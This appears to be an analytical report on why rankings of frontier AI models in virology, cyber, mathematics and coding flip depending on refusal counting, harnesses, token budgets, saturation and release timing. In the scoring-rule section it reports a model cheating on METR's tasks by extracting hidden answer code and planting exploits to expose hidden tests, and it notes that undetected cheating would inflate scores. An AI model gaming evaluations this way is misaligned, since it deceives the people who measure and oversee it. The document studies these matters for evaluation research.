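Excluding xAI's Grok models, the highest VCT score probably passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, then to Google and back to OpenAI between April 2025 and April 2026. Grok's reported scores are much higher and may not be comparable, so the table includes only Grok 4.6's, in the last row. SecureBio measured the scores for the OpenAI models below. The score for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, which tracks tests of dangerous capabilities, and the score for Grok 4.6 from xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

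| Date | Leading model | Developer | VCT score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 43.8% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 48% |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (probably) | Google | below 52% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, pre-release checkpoint | OpenAI | 52.0% |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | xAI | 67.4% (xAI's own figure) |

The table includes Gemini 3.1 Pro because it was the first model to outscore every virologist in SecureBio's comparison group. GPT-5.5 was the second, so Gemini probably had the highest score before GPT-5.5.

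SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, but that margin seems to reflect only how much the score varied across at least ten runs of the same test. The score also depends on which questions were chosen, and with 322 questions the standard error from that choice is about 2.8 percentage points. GPT-5.5's four-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is therefore about one standard error of the difference, unless a question-by-question comparison shows that GPT-5.5 was more consistently ahead.

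### Is Grok's score comparable?

Grok 4.6's 15-point lead over GPT-5.5 is far too large to be sampling error, but it may come from differences in how the test was run. VCT has both an open-ended and a multiple-choice format. xAI reports that it ran Grok at high reasoning effort without its production safeguards, but does not state which format it used, the number of runs or the margin of error.

The scoring rule alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose each question has five statements and a model judges each one correctly 87% of the time. It scores 50% if it has to get all five right to earn a point, and 87% if it earns a fifth of a point for each correct judgement.

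An older Grok result also suggests that the set-ups differ. LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test*, a page that collects published scores, lists Grok 4.1 Thinking at 61.0%. Yet GPT-5.5's 52.0% in April 2026 was higher than any score SecureBio had measured until then. SecureBio either hadn't tested that Grok model or had measured a much lower score for it.

If Grok's lead is real, it is a large rank reversal, because Grok 4.6 trails Claude Opus 5 on five of the six coding tests in the same document. xAI prints competitors' scores for those coding tests, but on VCT it compares Grok 4.6 only with its predecessor, Grok 4.5, which scored 65.5%. The two Groks differ by about six questions. xAI could find out whether the lead is real by running GPT-5.5 through the same set-up. If GPT-5.5 again scored about 52%, the lead would be real, but if it scored about 65%, the set-up would explain most of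 the gap.

The two Grok models don't even keep the same order across xAI's own biology tests:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VCT | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| LAB-Bench, practical laboratory questions | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| WMDP-Bio, knowledge with possible weapons uses | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| ProtocolQA, finding the main mistake in a procedure | 87.0% | 79.6% |

Grok 4.6 got seven points worse at finding the main mistake in a procedure, while its VCT score rose slightly, even though that task seems very similar to the troubleshooting that VCT measures. One of these changes may be noise. If neither is, "biology" is too broad a domain to have one ranking, even for two models from the same developer.

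Grok aside, no model family has held a lasting lead on VCT. The leader has probably changed three times in a year, each time to a recently released model, so general progress is enough to explain the changes. If xAI's scores are comparable with other developers' scores, Grok may have led through several releases, from Grok 4.1 Thinking to Grok 4.6. To call a family especially strong in virology, as Claude has been in software engineering, we would need to compare its VCT scores with its general scores over several generations.

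### GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's other tests

SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 and gave the newer one four static tests. OpenAI had switched off its separate filter for biological content, but the model itself could still refuse to answer questions.

| Static test | Score | Refused | Models with a higher score on the questions they answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
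| VCT | 52.0% | 0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | 0% | Claude Opus 4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.4 |
| World Class Bio | 53.2% | 4.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 |

GPT-5.5 leads outright only on VCT. Every model that ranked above it on the other tests refused more questions than it did. Claude Opus 4 refused over half the questions on the molecular biology test, even though the test covers methods that any laboratory in the field needs.

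World Class Bio has 96 questions on rare, advanced knowledge, and the models' ranking depends on how we count refusals. On answered questions, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2%, GPT-5.4 57.2% and GPT-5.2 56.2%. GPT-5.5 came fourth with 53.2%, assuming that its score also excludes refusals. The other three models each refused about 16% of the questions. If we count refusals as wrong answers, GPT-5.2 Pro falls to about 53%, GPT-5.4 to about 48% and GPT-5.2 to about 47%, while GPT-5.5 falls only to about 51% and moves up to second. This may be why SecureBio calls GPT-5.5 the second-highest model while naming three that beat it.

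SecureBio also gave the checkpoint two agentic tests. ABC-Bench has three tasks that combine biology with programming, and ABLE has nine on designing proteins with specialised biological AI models. On ABC-Bench, GPT-5.5 did at least as well as GPT-5.4 on every task but didn't beat the best existing score on any.

This looks like a reversal between static and agentic tests, with GPT-5.5 first in knowledge and other models ahead in practice. The scores of older models make that doubtful. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, tested eight models and people with biology PhDs or equivalent experience. These are the average scores on attempts that the models did not refuse, with substantial refusal rates in brackets:

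| Model | DNA fragment design | Screening evasion | Laboratory robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% (58%) | refused all | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% (50%) | refused all | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 39% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% (28%) | refused all | 73% (10%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| Human experts | 33% | 22% | 20% |

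Two of the three tasks already had a perfect score, so if SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with these results, no model could have beaten the record on either. Only screening evasion, which tests whether a model can get round the checks on DNA orders, left room for improvement. GPT-5.5 wholly or partly refused 23% of its attempts at that task, so its failure to beat Gemini there may also have little to do with ability.

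Screening evasion is the most useful of the three tasks for comparing capable models, but three of the strongest models refuse it. On fragment design, Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first when refusals are excluded. When refusals count as failures, it scores 42% and ranks sixth of the eight models, behind the downloadable Kimi K2.5.

ABC-Bench also depends heavily on programming. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* notes that the models outperformed the human experts most consistently at coding. A model could therefore rise in this ranking by getting better at Python, without learning more biology.

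GPT-5.5 performed about as well as other leading models on ABLE when SecureBio excluded refused attempts. But it refused in most attempts on most tasks, which left few to compare.

### What a refused question does to a score

If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, then

raw score = (1 − r) × a,

where r is the refusal rate and a is the refusal-corrected score, the model's accuracy on only those questions that it didn't refuse. The raw score tells us roughly how much an ordinary user would get from the model with its safeguards in place. Someone who can get past the safeguards would care about the model's accuracy on all the questions, and neither score measures that.

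The refusal-corrected score is too high if the model refuses the harder questions. For example, suppose two equally capable models take a test with 60 routine questions and 40 sensitive ones. If they answered everything, both would get 80% of the routine questions and 40% of the sensitive ones right, but the second model refuses every sensitive question. Leaving out refused questions, the first model scores 64% and the second scores 80%.

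| | Answers everything | Refuses sensitive questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score | 64% | 48% |
| Refusal-corrected score | 64% | 80% |

The cautious model is 16 points behind on the raw scores but 16 points ahead on the corrected scores, and neither result shows that the models are equal.

We can at least work out limits. If u is the accuracy the model would have had on the questions it refused, then

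full accuracy = (1 − r) × a + r × u.

Since u is between 0 and 1, full accuracy is at least the raw score and at most the raw score plus the refusal rate. A model that refuses 35% of the questions and gets 66% of the rest right has a raw score of 43%, so its full accuracy is between 43% and 78%.

GPT-5.4 refused 35% of SecureBio's pathogen test and scored above GPT-5.5's 64.7% on the rest, and so did Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%. Suppose that both got 66% of their answered questions right:

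| Model | Refused | Full accuracy | Accuracy needed on refused questions to match GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 checkpoint | 0.1% | 65% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 43–78% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 90% | 7–97% | 65% |

The range for Claude Opus 4 is so wide that its score is almost useless for ranking. GPT-5.4's position is also uncertain. Had it answered the questions it refused and scored more than about four points lower on them than on the others, it would have fallen behind GPT-5.5. A gap that large seems quite possible, because models presumably refuse the more specialised questions.

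SecureBio could narrow this down with data it already has. GPT-5.5 answered practically every question, so its results show whether the ones GPT-5.4 refused were harder. If GPT-5.5 got 70% on the questions GPT-5.4 answered and 55% on the ones it refused, its overall score would still be about 65%, but it would lead GPT-5.4 by 70% to 66% on the questions both models answered. We still wouldn't know how GPT-5.4 would have done on the questions it refused.

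The correction assumes that a refusal gives the user nothing, which isn't always true. On several ABLE tasks, GPT-5.5's raw score was higher than the share of attempts it didn't refuse, which would be impossible if refusals earned no points. SecureBio found that after declining and offering a safer alternative, the model sometimes supplied much of what the original task required. On one task it stated a refusal in every attempt and still earned points. Leaving such attempts out of the corrected score omits help that a user would have received.

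### A first place that depends on refusals

A larger agentic test shows how refusals can change the leader. Wang, Xu and colleagues, in *BioSecBench-Function*, gave models 111 tasks that involved working out from experimental data what a virus, bacterium or toxin does. They ran 22 combinations of model and harness three times on each task. These three results show the effect of refusals:

| Model and harness | Refused | Refusals excluded | Refusals counted as failures |
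| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 17% | 50.3% | 42.3% |
| Grok 4.6 in Grok Build | 0.6% | 44.1% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in PI | 35% | 38% | 25% |

Opus 5 ranks first if we exclude refusals, and Grok 4.6 ranks first if we count them as failures. If Opus 5 attempted every task, it would score between 42% and 59%. Grok's score falls within that range, so either could lead. But Opus 5 would match Grok by succeeding on only about 11% of the tasks it refused. It succeeded on half of the tasks it attempted, so it would probably lead if it attempted everything.

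That is a judgement about the most likely order, and the scores are too close to confirm it. With 111 tasks, each score has a standard error of up to 4.7 percentage points. If we treat the two scores as independent, the six-point gap on attempted tasks is about one standard error of the difference.

GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on all the tasks, including those it refused, could be anywhere from 25% to 60%, so even it could in principle be the best of the three. But it is probably behind Grok, because it would need to succeed on 54% of the tasks it refused to match Grok, and it succeeded on only 38% of those it attempted.

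Refusals can also distort the results of a single model. On tasks about how easily a pathogen spreads, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100% in one harness and 58% in another. Wang and colleagues explain that the model refused tasks in the first harness that it attempted and failed in the second. When they counted refusals as failures, the scores fell to 38% and 36%.

Every refusal by an Anthropic model in this test came from a filter that blocked the request or the response, not from the model itself. This matters for risk because someone with approved access could use an unfiltered version, and we don't know how that version would score on the blocked tasks. The harness also affected how often the filters blocked Opus 5, whose refusal rate was 17% in Claude Code and 9% in another harness.

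Grok almost never refused here, but it refused more often on another test from LatchBio, the company behind BioSecBench-Function, that disguises hazardous requests as ordinary research. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the disguised requests and completed 64.8% of the routine tasks. It was the only model above 50% on both. A low refusal rate on legitimate research may therefore show that a model is good at telling the two kinds of request apart, although Grok still failed to refuse about four in ten of the disguised requests.

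Some testers avoid the problem of scoring refusals by leaving models out. IQuest Lab's *UBio ARCK*, a ranking of models on life-science tasks, omits the Claude family because those models refused a substantial share of the questions. This is more honest than giving them a very low score, but it means the top-ranked model is only the best of those included.

### One index for biology

SecureBio combines its tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as the general ECI. The index is part of a public dashboard covering more than three years of models from nine companies. SecureBio runs every model in the same configuration, which removes the main objection to comparing Grok's VCT score with GPT-5.5's. SecureBio did not name a leader when it announced the index. It updates the dashboard as new models come out, so any ranking taken from it needs a date.

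A model's position on an index like this can depend on how the index treats refusals. The earlier model that refused 35% of a test scored 66% on the rest, or 43% if refusals count as wrong answers. If the test has a slope of 0.2, the corrected score of 66% implies a capability 4.7 points higher than the raw score of 43% does, which is more than the gap between most leading models on the general index. Averaging over many tests won't remove the error if the model refuses questions on most of them, because refusals lower the raw score each time.

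The index also puts VCT and ABC-Bench on one scale, which is reasonable if the same models do well on both. But the tests may need separate rankings for different users, because a person planning an experiment by hand needs the knowledge that VCT measures and may not need a model that can program a laboratory robot.

### From a test score to help in the laboratory

The best evidence on whether these scores translate into practical help is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In it, 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks modelled on work in viral genetics, some with access to AI models and some without. Those with access were an estimated 1.42 times as successful, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

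The trial used models from mid-2025, when o3 already outscored 94% of virologists on VCT. Scores at that level evidently didn't guarantee a large benefit to beginners. One likely reason is that a VCT question starts with a clear description of the problem, often with a useful picture, while a beginner may not notice that anything has gone wrong. An experienced biologist could describe the problem properly and might gain much more, but the trial didn't measure the benefit to experts. Later models may help beginners more.

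Test scores can understate practical help too. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write code for a real laboratory robot, with a person passing error messages back to it. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly, a higher success rate than the model achieved in simulation. The person supplied no biological expertise but made sure the model fixed its mistakes.

Laboratory trials are unlikely to replace question tests for ranking models. If 10% of beginners succeeded at a task with one model and 15% with another, researchers would need about 680 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing just two models would therefore take nearly nine times as many people as the 2026 trial had, and both models would probably be out of date before the results were ready.

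## Test conditions that create or hide reversals

Counting refusals differently moved one Claude model from first place to sixth on a biology test. Other test conditions can change rankings as much, including in coding and mathematics, where refusals are unlikely.

### Harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A model scores well if it solves them in few actions compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, published results from two harnesses on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives them in full. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long histories.

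| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra with no reasoning effort in the second harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points and cost less ($23,457 against $26,098). Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% from the second harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage made this mistake. The like-for-like comparison, with both models in the Standard harness, is 62.7% against 7.8%.

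A harness can also make two model families look unequal. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in the official harness, 22 points more than Sol, although Epoch AI rates their general capability almost equally, at 161.6 and 161.1. The harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that fixing both problems raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

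We don't know whether Sol or Opus 5 would lead if both kept their reasoning. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol appears to put it ahead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that claim, but OpenAI used the public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% comes from games that ARC Prize holds back. In the official harness, Sol scored 1.7 times as high on the public games as on the held-back ones, a difference of 5.5 points. Scaling 38.3% down by the same factor gives about 22%, below Opus 5, while subtracting 5.5 points gives about 33%, above it.

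Opus 5 might also have scored higher under other conditions. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that there was time to test the model only at high effort. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running agents, claims to have reached 99.95% with Opus 5 in its own harness. If that figure holds up, a helpful enough harness brings both developers' models to about the maximum score and removes the gap between them.

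François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can switch on, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He concedes that this may put different developers' models on unequal terms. Testing every model in the same minimal harness has the same problem when one model family's training relies more on features the harness lacks.

Harnesses also matter in hazardous domains. In September the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models without a harness and ranked them by how well they could find software flaws and break into a company network. Claude Mythos came first with 80 points and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. When Booz Allen gave Sonnet 5 an attack harness, it rivalled Mythos, according to TNW's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen sells a product for disrupting autonomous attacks,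 so it benefits from the message that even weak models are dangerous. Mythos had no harness in this comparison, so the result can't establish a new ranking, but it does suggest that a low rank without a harness is poor evidence that a model is safe.

### Scoring rule

METR's usual time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) got three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

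| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the usual rule, which doesn't count cheating as success. If cheating counts as success, Sol is far ahead of Opus 4.6. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings. At five ECI points per doubling, that equals 23 points, or more than a year and a half of frontier progress.

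Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data from several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a capable model. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art.

The usual rule lowers the scores of models that cheat often, and METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. But the rule penalizes only the cheating that testers notice, so a model that hid its cheating better than Sol would score higher even if it were no better at software. Cheating rates may also depend on how the instructions are worded, so two testers who apply the same rule could still rank the same models differently.

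### Compute budget

A larger budget raises most scores, but it reverses an order only if one model gains more than another. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) reports such a reversal among four downloadable models, tested with limits of 64 to 4,096 tokens per answer. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% with 256 tokens. When the limit was 1,024 tokens and nothing else had changed, GPT-OSS scored 92.3% and no other model scored more than 80.2%. Both leads are far larger than chance would produce.

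Much of this comes from cutting models off before they finish. Qwen-3 32B, one of the four models, writes out long reasoning before it answers, and even with a limit of 4,096 tokens it was cut off on 60% of a set of graduate science questions. On competition mathematics at the same limit, GPT-OSS led across the full set of problems, but Qwen led on those that all four models finished. The first ranking is more useful to a buyer with a tight budget, and the second to someone worried about what a patient attacker could achieve, though the problems every model finishes are probably the easier ones.

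Tests of frontier agents allow thousands of times as many tokens, and the evidence for reversals there is less direct. AISI's researchers gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models much larger budgets than usual. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, report these average gains:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
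| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |

Extra tokens help with coding as well as mathematics. *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on the two coding tests was about 25% higher when AISI allowed ten million tokens instead of one million. Comparing FrontierMath with SWE-Bench Pro can hide this effect, because the FrontierMath budget rose tenfold and the SWE-Bench Pro budget less than twofold, and the usual coding tests already allow more tokens.

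The average gain on FrontierMath had a spread of ±11.0 points, almost as large as the gain itself. Two models five points apart at one million tokens could therefore easily change places at ten million. But the experiment used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so the size of the spread is uncertain.

Newer models gain most from larger token budgets. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving at smaller budgets than their successors did. Because this happened in both model families, a low cap mainly hides differences between generations. In cyber, AISI estimates that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' time horizon at an 80% success rate from about two hours to 14. A cap can also create a small lead. On one long cyber challenge, GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview only after AISI removed the cap.

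Large gaps in ability tend to persist when the token budget changes. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four sizes of the Qwen3.5 model up to 50 million tokens on a shape-packing puzzle, and the largest model led at every budget. At 500,000 tokens it was already 525 Elo points ahead of the 27-billion-parameter model, which corresponds to winning about 95% of head-to-head comparisons. The smaller models' results varied more between trials, so counting only the best attempt would help them more.

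Equal token budgets can also be unequal in money, because token prices differ. Choosing one measure over the other doesn't always change which model ranks first. On a defensive security test in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost and with fewer tokens than some of its rivals.

### Saturation

When models get nearly everything right, their order depends on the few remaining failures, some of which come from errors in the test. Suppose 15 of 500 questions have a wrong answer in the key. Model A gets 99% of the other 485 right and model B gets 98%, which puts A about five questions ahead. If B matches the faulty key on eight questions and A on two, B finishes first by about one question. A model trained on the answer key would have this advantage.

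Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how little rank order means when scores are near the ceiling. In the Standard harness, its score rose with each increase in effort, gaining 45 points from low to max. In the Provider Adapter, all six settings scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, and high effort beat max. That small reversal doesn't show that more effort makes Astra worse at puzzles. For the same reason, a rival that trailed Astra by a point or two in the Provider Adapter would be impossible to rank against it.

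Saturation affects hazard tests as well. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded so often on the longest tasks in AISI's set of short cyber challenges that AISI could put only a very loose upper limit on their time horizons. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, so the set has no tasks hard enough to show where either model starts to fail. David Slater of the security company Armadin told Axios that his firm found public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025.

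A saturated test mainly understates the better model, whichever family it belongs to, because that model has no room left to score higher. A real reversal can therefore go unnoticed if one of the two tests is too easy.

### Who ran the test

Developers choose which results to publish and often choose the test settings. OpenAI's launch table for Astra took each model's best score at any effort level, which favours models with many settings. If a model has six equally good settings and each score has a standard error of three points, the best of the six scores will be 3.8 points too high on average. The score of a rival tested once will not be inflated in this way.

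The same table gave three different scores for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 within about a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Astra stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Fable 5.1 doubled and then shrank again:

| Copy of the page | Fable 5.1's score | Astra's lead | Chance of such a lead if the models were equal |
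| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 87.8% | 4 problems | 6–11% |
| 3 September, 5:17 p.m. | 78% | 8 problems | 0.4–1% |
| 4 September | 83% | 6 problems | 2–4% |

The last column gives ranges because the values depend on whether Fable 5.1 solved the one problem that Astra missed. At the usual 5% level, Astra's lead is statistically significant for the second and third figures but not for the first.

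OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. That is true, and some of the edits helped its rival, such as the one that raised Fable 5.1 from 56.6% to 58.1% on HealthBench Professional, a medical test. OpenAI also doesn't seem to understate Claude's mathematics as a rule, since its Tier 4 figure for the older Fable 5 agrees with the 88% that Epoch AI measured itself. The problem with the Fable 5.1 figure is that readers couldn't see what had changed between the three versions.

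Independent tests can rank models differently from the results a developer selects. TNW reports that when Astra came out, Artificial Analysis's own runs put it behind Fable 5.1 on coding as well as on the general index. On coding, Astra scored 67 and Fable 5.1 scored 70. Epoch AI uses some developers' figures in its index, but adds its own runs and independent leaderboards, which include both good and bad results.

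Outside evaluations can also be only partly independent. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval of METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Release timing

The top model on Epoch AI's general index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5. In eight of those changes, one OpenAI model replaced another. The median leader held first place for about seven weeks, and some leads were well within the margin of error.

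According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A model released later therefore has an advantage regardless of its family. The next table assumes that both models matched the frontier at release and that domain scores deviate from general capability by a standard deviation of 3 points, as before.

| Time between releases | Expected general lead | Chance that the newer model leads in a given domain |
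| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 weeks | 1.9 points | 67% |
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 80% |
| 6 months | 7 points | 95% |

Someone who compares a new Claude with a six-month-old GPT on coding, and a new GPT with a six-month-old Claude on mathematics, will probably find a reversal even if the two families have identical strengths.

The ARC-AGI-3 record also moved back and forth between companies. Claude Opus 4.8 held it on 1 June with 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Sol took it in July with 7.8%, Opus 5 took it back on 24 July with 30.2%, and Astra passed them all in September. A comparison of the companies behind Opus and Sol on unfamiliar puzzles would have given opposite results in mid-July and in August.

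The date on a ranking can also mislead, because testers don't include every model at once. Opus 5 entered Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) at number one in the October update, although it had been available since July, before the first edition came out. Its entry therefore reflects Booz Allen's testing schedule rather than a sudden advance by Anthropic. Four of the top ten models in that update were new to the index.

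AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

### A six-part check

Before treating a rank reversal as resolved, a reader can ask six things about the scores in both domains:

1. **Same date.** Did the two models come out within a few weeks of each other?
2. **Comparable harness.** Did both use the same software, or each the software its developer recommends?
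3. **Equal budget.** Did both have the same limit on tokens or money, and the same number of attempts?
4. **Refusals handled.** Would the order survive if refused questions counted differently?
5. **Error smaller than the gap.** Is the lead larger than chance would easily produce?
6. **A second test.** Does another test in the same domain give the same order?

The claim that in September GPT-6 Astra was better at mathematics and Fable 5.1 was better at coding is a good one to test. OpenAI's Tier 4 scores provide the mathematics comparison, and Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, as it stood when Astra came out, provides the coding comparison.

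| Check | Mathematics: Astra ahead | Coding: Fable 5.1 ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same date | Yes | Yes |
| Comparable harness | Unclear for Fable 5.1 | Yes, each in its developer's own tool |
| Equal budget | Unclear | Unclear |
| Refusals handled | Yes, little reason to refuse | Probably |
| Error smaller than the gap | Yes on OpenAI's latest figure, no on its first | Doubtful for a three-point lead |
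| A second test | Yes, but weakly | No |

The mathematics result holds up fairly well, because on the second test, FrontierMath Erdős, Astra solved two open problems and Fable 5.1 solved none. The coding result fails the last check, because Astra scored higher on Terminal-Bench, WebDev Arena and FrontierSWE. So the claimed reversal is only half established. To settle it, an independent tester would have to run both models on Tier 4 and FrontierSWE with the same token limit and publish the result for each task.

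## Combining domain orderings into one risk ranking

Even if every domain ranking passed all six checks, somebody would still have to combine them into a single risk ranking, and the method of combining can decide which model comes first. Take three invented models with scores out of 100 in three hazardous domains:

| Model | Cyber | Virology | AI research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 50 | 60 |
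| B | 70 | 70 | 68 |
| C | 55 | 85 | 55 |

A is a hacking specialist, C is a virology specialist and B is fairly good at everything. Three reasonable rules put three different models first:

| Rule | A | B | C | First |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 66.7 | 69.3 | 65.0 | B |
| Highest single score | 90 | 70 | 85 | A |
| Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 | 60.0 | 69.6 | 73.0 | C |

The mean suits someone who thinks the three domains matter equally and that a strength in one makes up for a weakness in another. The highest score suits someone who worries most about a model's most dangerous capability. The last rule gives virology three times the weight of each other domain, which makes sense if an engineered pandemic would be much worse than a cyberattack.

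If every combination of weights were equally likely, B would rank first 37.5% of the time, A 36% and C 27%. We can therefore learn very little from the scores alone about which model to worry about most.

Most benchmarks combine scores by taking the mean. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) describes this as following "unspoken utilitarian principles", since utilitarians judge outcomes by adding up everyone's welfare. Anyone who averages hazard scores gives them equal weight, even if unintentionally.

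### When every rule agrees

We don't need weights to compare two models when model X dominates model Y, meaning that X scores at least as high in every domain and higher in at least one. If a higher score counts as more dangerous, no rule for combining the scores can rank Y above X.

None of the three invented models dominates another. Suppose a fourth model, D, scores 60, 60 and 50. B dominates D, but A is worse than D at virology and C is worse than D at cyber. Without weights, we can say only that B ranks above D. A ranking that leaves some pairs unranked, like this one, is called a partial order.

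OpenAI's two November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, have the same threshold levels in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for every hazard except AI self-improvement, where Astra's is higher. Astra therefore dominates Sol on these levels, and we can decide which model needs more care without weighing cyber risk against biological risk. But the levels are coarse, so Sol could still be slightly better than Astra at biology.

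Dominance gets rarer as the number of domains grows. If two models are equally capable overall and their strengths are independent, the chance that one of them leads in every domain is 1 in 4 with three domains and 1 in 512 with ten. A model with a large general lead will usually dominate, as the earlier calculation of reversals implies. Testers should ignore differences within the margin of error, or one lucky result could hide a clear case of dominance.

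### Points without a common unit of harm

A mean treats a point in cyber as equal to a point in virology. If the virology testers switched to a harder test that halved every model's score, model A would average 58.3, B 57.7 and C 50.8. A would overtake B even though no model had changed.

Putting the domains on similar scales doesn't make their scores comparable as measures of risk. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on each of Epoch AI's domain indices, but there is no reason to expect a 20-point gap to mean the same amount of harm in cyber as in mathematics or software engineering.

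The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains why the problem is hard to fix. A test score is an indirect measure of a skill, and the skill is an indirect measure of what we care about. Two models usually rank in the same order on all three, but the size of the gap between them isn't preserved. For an autopilot, only the last fraction of a percent of reliability may matter, while in scientific research any nonzero success rate might be transformative.

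The success rate at which a model becomes dangerous probably differs by domain. A hacker who can easily try again benefits even from a low success rate, while someone working with a dangerous virus may need nearly every step to go right. An improvement from 50 to 60 points could therefore matter a lot in cyber but hardly at all in virology, where the dangerous improvement might be from 85 to 95.

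The obvious common unit is expected damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten extra points in cyber cause $2 billion of damage a year, and ten extra points in virology add one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a pandemic costing $10 trillion, or $1 billion a year. Cyber should then have twice the weight of virology and, leaving AI research aside, A ranks first. But if the added chance is one in 1,000, virology's expected damage is $10 billion a year, it gets five times the weight of cyber, and C ranks first.

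Nobody can currently estimate that probability to within a factor of ten. The randomized trial of laboratory beginners couldn't even establish whether access to AI models made them more successful.

### Letting the domains vote

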